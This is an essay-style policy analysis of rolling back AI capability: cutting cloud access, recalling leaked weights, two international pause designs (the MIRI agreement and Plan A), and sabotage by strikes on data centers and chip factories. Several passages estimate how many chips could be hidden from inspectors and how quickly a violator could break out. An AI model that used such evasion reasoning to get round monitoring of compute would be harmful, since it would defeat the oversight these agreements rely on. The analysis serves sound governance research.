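Canceling access is the quickest form of rollback and can happen without notice, as it did to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. But the chips still exist, so canceling a tenant's access to rented chips transfers latent capability from the tenant to the owner. The tenant also keeps its staff and any weights it has copied. It can look for another provider, so the effect lasts only if most host countries cooperate.

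Rented cloud computing is useful in negotiations because access is as easy to restore as to cut. A government could offer access in return for inspections and withdraw it if the renter cheated. Under the Iran deal, Iran similarly accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief.

Capability is much harder to reduce in staff. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, which is few enough to support with grants or other jobs. But money would be less persuasive than it was for weapons scientists in Russia in the 1990s, because AI researchers can easily find well-paid work. Changing jobs would also erode their skills less. A bomb designer who moved to civilian physics lost practice in weapons design, but an engineer who moves from a frontier laboratory to a company that trains medical models stays in practice at preparing data and running clusters.

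Iraq's experience suggests that breaking up teams and closing their facilities would reduce latent capability more than finding each person a new job. For AI, this would mean keeping experienced groups away from large computing clusters for years. Even then, strong models could supply some of the missing skill, and their capabilities don't fade over time. An agreement that left those models in use would preserve part of the know-how it was meant to disperse.

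### Why published weights cannot be recalled

After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies or links, but the model kept circulating. Such requests can still be worthwhile. If the main hosting sites and cloud companies dropped a dangerous model, casual users would have trouble finding or running it, though anyone who already had the file would be unaffected.

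The next option is to limit the hardware. A copy of Kimi K3 needs about 20 H100s, so a government that tracked every small cluster could make it harder to run. The limit would weaken over time, because the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 percent a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Twenty H100s cost about $625,000 in 2025. At that rate, equivalent chips would cost

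$625,000 × 0.7^5 ≈ $105,000

five years later, though memory may not get cheaper as fast.

The remaining option is to wait for the model to become outdated, which works against a moving threshold. If nobody published a better open-weight model, the three-month lag of December 2026 would grow to 15 months by December 2027, and a country that relied on the existing model would become less competitive each month.

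Waiting doesn't reduce the risk from a model that has already crossed a fixed threshold of dangerous capability. A model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus will still be able to in 2035, when hardware is cheaper and people have found better ways to use the model. Further training can also make old weights more capable, as Moonshot showed by turning K3 into K3.1 Pro.

Hacking falls somewhere in between. Defenders can use newer models to find and repair the flaws an old model can exploit. This raises the skill needed to break into a well-run company, but it doesn't protect a hospital with ten-year-old software.

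A pause in AI development removes even the benefit of waiting, because published models no longer fall behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues make a related argument for stopping early. Once someone has trained a model whose use could cause a catastrophe, an agreement has to control who runs models as well as who trains them, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

### Two designs for a pause

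The MIRI agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would move nearly all AI chips into monitored sites, where they could keep running existing models. It would cap training at 10^24 FLOP and ban research that advances general AI. Inspectors would check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and states that broke the rules or stayed outside would face export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their AI projects. The pause would last, possibly for decades, until researchers could show that much more capable AI was safe.

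This would leave a great deal of latent capability in place. At 40 percent utilization, a monitored data center with 100,000 H100e whose government threw out the inspectors would reach the 10^24 limit in

10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 25,000 seconds,

or about seven hours. A frontier run on the mid-2026 trend would take the same site two years, or 72 days with ten times as many chips. Matching that frontier would still be some way short of superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything), which the agreement is meant to prevent.

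Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that keeping the chips makes breakout too quick. They estimate that if countries scrapped the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposed agreement keeps the chips to make it politically easier and to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and it relies on verification and a willingness to enforce the rules. They also argue that governments can't ignore old chips even if new ones will soon outnumber them, because a million unmonitored chips can do the same work, and so pose the same danger, whatever their share of the total.

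Scher and colleagues propose a ban on research to stop algorithmic progress from reducing the compute needed for a given capability, which the ageing of chips cannot prevent. Without the ban, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters and eventually monitor home computers. A single discovery could also reduce the compute needed suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced it 7.2-fold, about two years' progress at the usual rate.

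The other design is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and usually called Plan A. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries take joint control of new chips and move existing ones to data centers that each side can audit. Plan A estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. AI developers keep training stronger models under a ceiling that both governments raise together, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most capable human experts. They then use these models to work on making superintelligence safe. The fullest summary is Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write the scenario.

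| | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Moved to monitored sites; new production tracked | Moved to audited sites; total grows rapidly |
| Training | Banned above 10^24 FLOP | Allowed up to a jointly rising ceiling |
| Research | Frontier research banned | Published, but regulated to slow it |
| Existing open weights | Use allowed, large modifications banned | Left alone |
| New open weights | Allowed only below the training limit | Banned after 2030 |
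| Planned length | Possibly decades | About ten years |

Under Plan A, latent capability increases during the agreement. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. If China still had about 10 percent of the total, its 20 million H100e could complete a mid-2026 frontier training run in under four days. The 1.8 million H100e in the country at the end of 2025 would need about 40 days. Compute keeps growing after the start of 2029, which also shortens the response window in Gan's model.

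The AI Futures Project's plan deters open cheating mainly by threatening to destroy the cheater's chips. Chips would eventually contain software that lets either government stop them. The plan would also put American data centers in places such as Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese weapons, and apparently Chinese data centers in Canada. When a reader objected that Mongolia's power grid is tiny, the project replied that new power stations would go up alongside the data centers.

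The same reasoning explains why the plan favors progress from more chips over progress from better algorithms. Governments can destroy chips if the agreement fails, but they can't destroy ideas. Yet the plan also requires companies to publish their research, on the grounds that they would invest less in new algorithms if competitors could copy them at once. Critics reply that publication cannot be undone, and that new methods might make old open-weight models dangerous. According to one participant in the discussion, one of the plan's authors has since accepted that slowing research would depend mostly on regulation rather than transparency. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence supports open research because it would make AI safety much easier to check, but says that the United States would also lose a large part of its lead over China.

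Several readers asked why governments wouldn't dismantle the chip industry. One estimated that rebuilding it and training advanced models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would make the collapse of an agreement much less dangerous. The AI Futures Project answered that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main worry was that 100,000 hidden chips, which would matter little in a world full of chips, could be decisive in a world with few. The reader replied that most chips would break after about five years. But at Llama 3's failure rate, 62,000 of the 100,000 would still work after five years, so the worry is reasonable.

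Hidden chips are a problem for Plan A as well. Missing 1.5 percent of 20 million H100e would leave 300,000 hidden, and Plan A's account of Chinese cheating assumes about 500,000. In 90 days, 500,000 H100e could complete 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the Grok 4 training run. Plan A still predicts that such a project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence, because it would have far less compute for experiments than a leading developer in 2029. That estimate depends on how much the cheater can learn from everyone else, whose research it could read under Plan A.

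Other critics fear a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten replies that the rules for chip factories and data centers resemble American rules for addictive medicines and would barely affect people who own phones and laptops. Training one frontier model on such devices would take an estimated 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and laptops, too many to gather in secret. Astral Codex Ten accepts that banning new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom, but argues that companies probably wouldn't give away models that cost $10 billion to train.

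The political objection is harder to answer. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that *AI 2040* gives its own plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. If it did happen, *AI 2040* puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or weaken seriously within ten years at 48 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare he regrets that the scenario has no serious domestic regulation until after a deal with China. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he said the United States should regulate first and then invite China to match it. He suggested, for example, requiring companies to spend 80 percent of their compute on serving customers. A company that now splits its compute equally between research and serving customers would have to cut research compute by 60 percent, but it could reverse the change in a day.

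The choice between the two designs depends largely on how long an agreement would last. Plan A allows latent capability to grow in the hope that researchers will make superintelligence safe before the agreement fails. If the agreement failed after five years, both countries would have far more chips and better methods than when they started. The MIRI agreement would leave them closer to where they began, but it might have to survive for several decades, and few arms control agreements have lasted that long.

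### Rollback by force

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states will, and should, deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. DatacenterDynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations* describes means of sabotage ranging from espionage, blackmailed insiders and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers and their power supplies.

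The threat deters only if an attack would cause a long delay. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* models how strikes on chips would affect the date of superintelligence and generally finds a delay of one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario achieved more than three. The main reason is that new chips quickly replace the lost ones. Suppose a country's stock grows 2.5-fold a year and an attacker destroys 90 percent of it once, leaving the factories and their deliveries intact. The stock returns to its old size after

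ln 1.9 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.7 years,

or about eight months. Two years after the attack, it is only two months behind schedule.

Bombing the few factories that make and package advanced chips works much better, but mainly if it happens early, because later the defender already has most of the chips it needs. The longest delays come from destroying 90 percent of existing chips, hitting the factories, and then destroying 90 percent of new chips every month, which would amount to a continuing war. Even without the monthly strikes, an attacker would have to hit dozens of sites in a country with nuclear weapons.

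The defender can also concentrate its surviving chips. In the model, a government that gives 90 percent of them to its leading developer nearly cancels the effect of a single large strike on both data centers and factories. After a weaker attack, such as a blockade of Taiwan, the developer could end up with more computing power than it had before the attack.

Data centers have been damaged in wartime, though not in an attempt to stop AI. In March 2026, during the second war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. It advised customers to move their work to other regions. AI developers could move their model weights too, so a strike that destroyed every chip at a site might not destroy any models.

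How fast a data center could recover from an attack depends on what survived. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build from nothing. But xAI says it built the first part of Colossus, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days by using an existing factory building. If an attack spared the building and the power supply, the owner would mostly need to wait for new chips. If it destroyed the substation, replacement transformers could take two years or more to arrive.

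Peacetime building speeds also vary widely between countries. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) rank the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive places for data centers, largely because big projects move fastest there. They rank Germany as the slowest. They estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million, so owners would have a strong reason to rebuild quickly. A government at war could also waive permits and give data centers priority for electricity.

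Attacking a program can also drive it into secrecy. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret enrichment program that eventually employed thousands of people, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 war. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* similarly predicts that a country whose data centers are attacked will move its AI projects to dispersed, hardened sites under military control. Inspectors would probably have no access to these sites, and satellites might not find the smaller ones.
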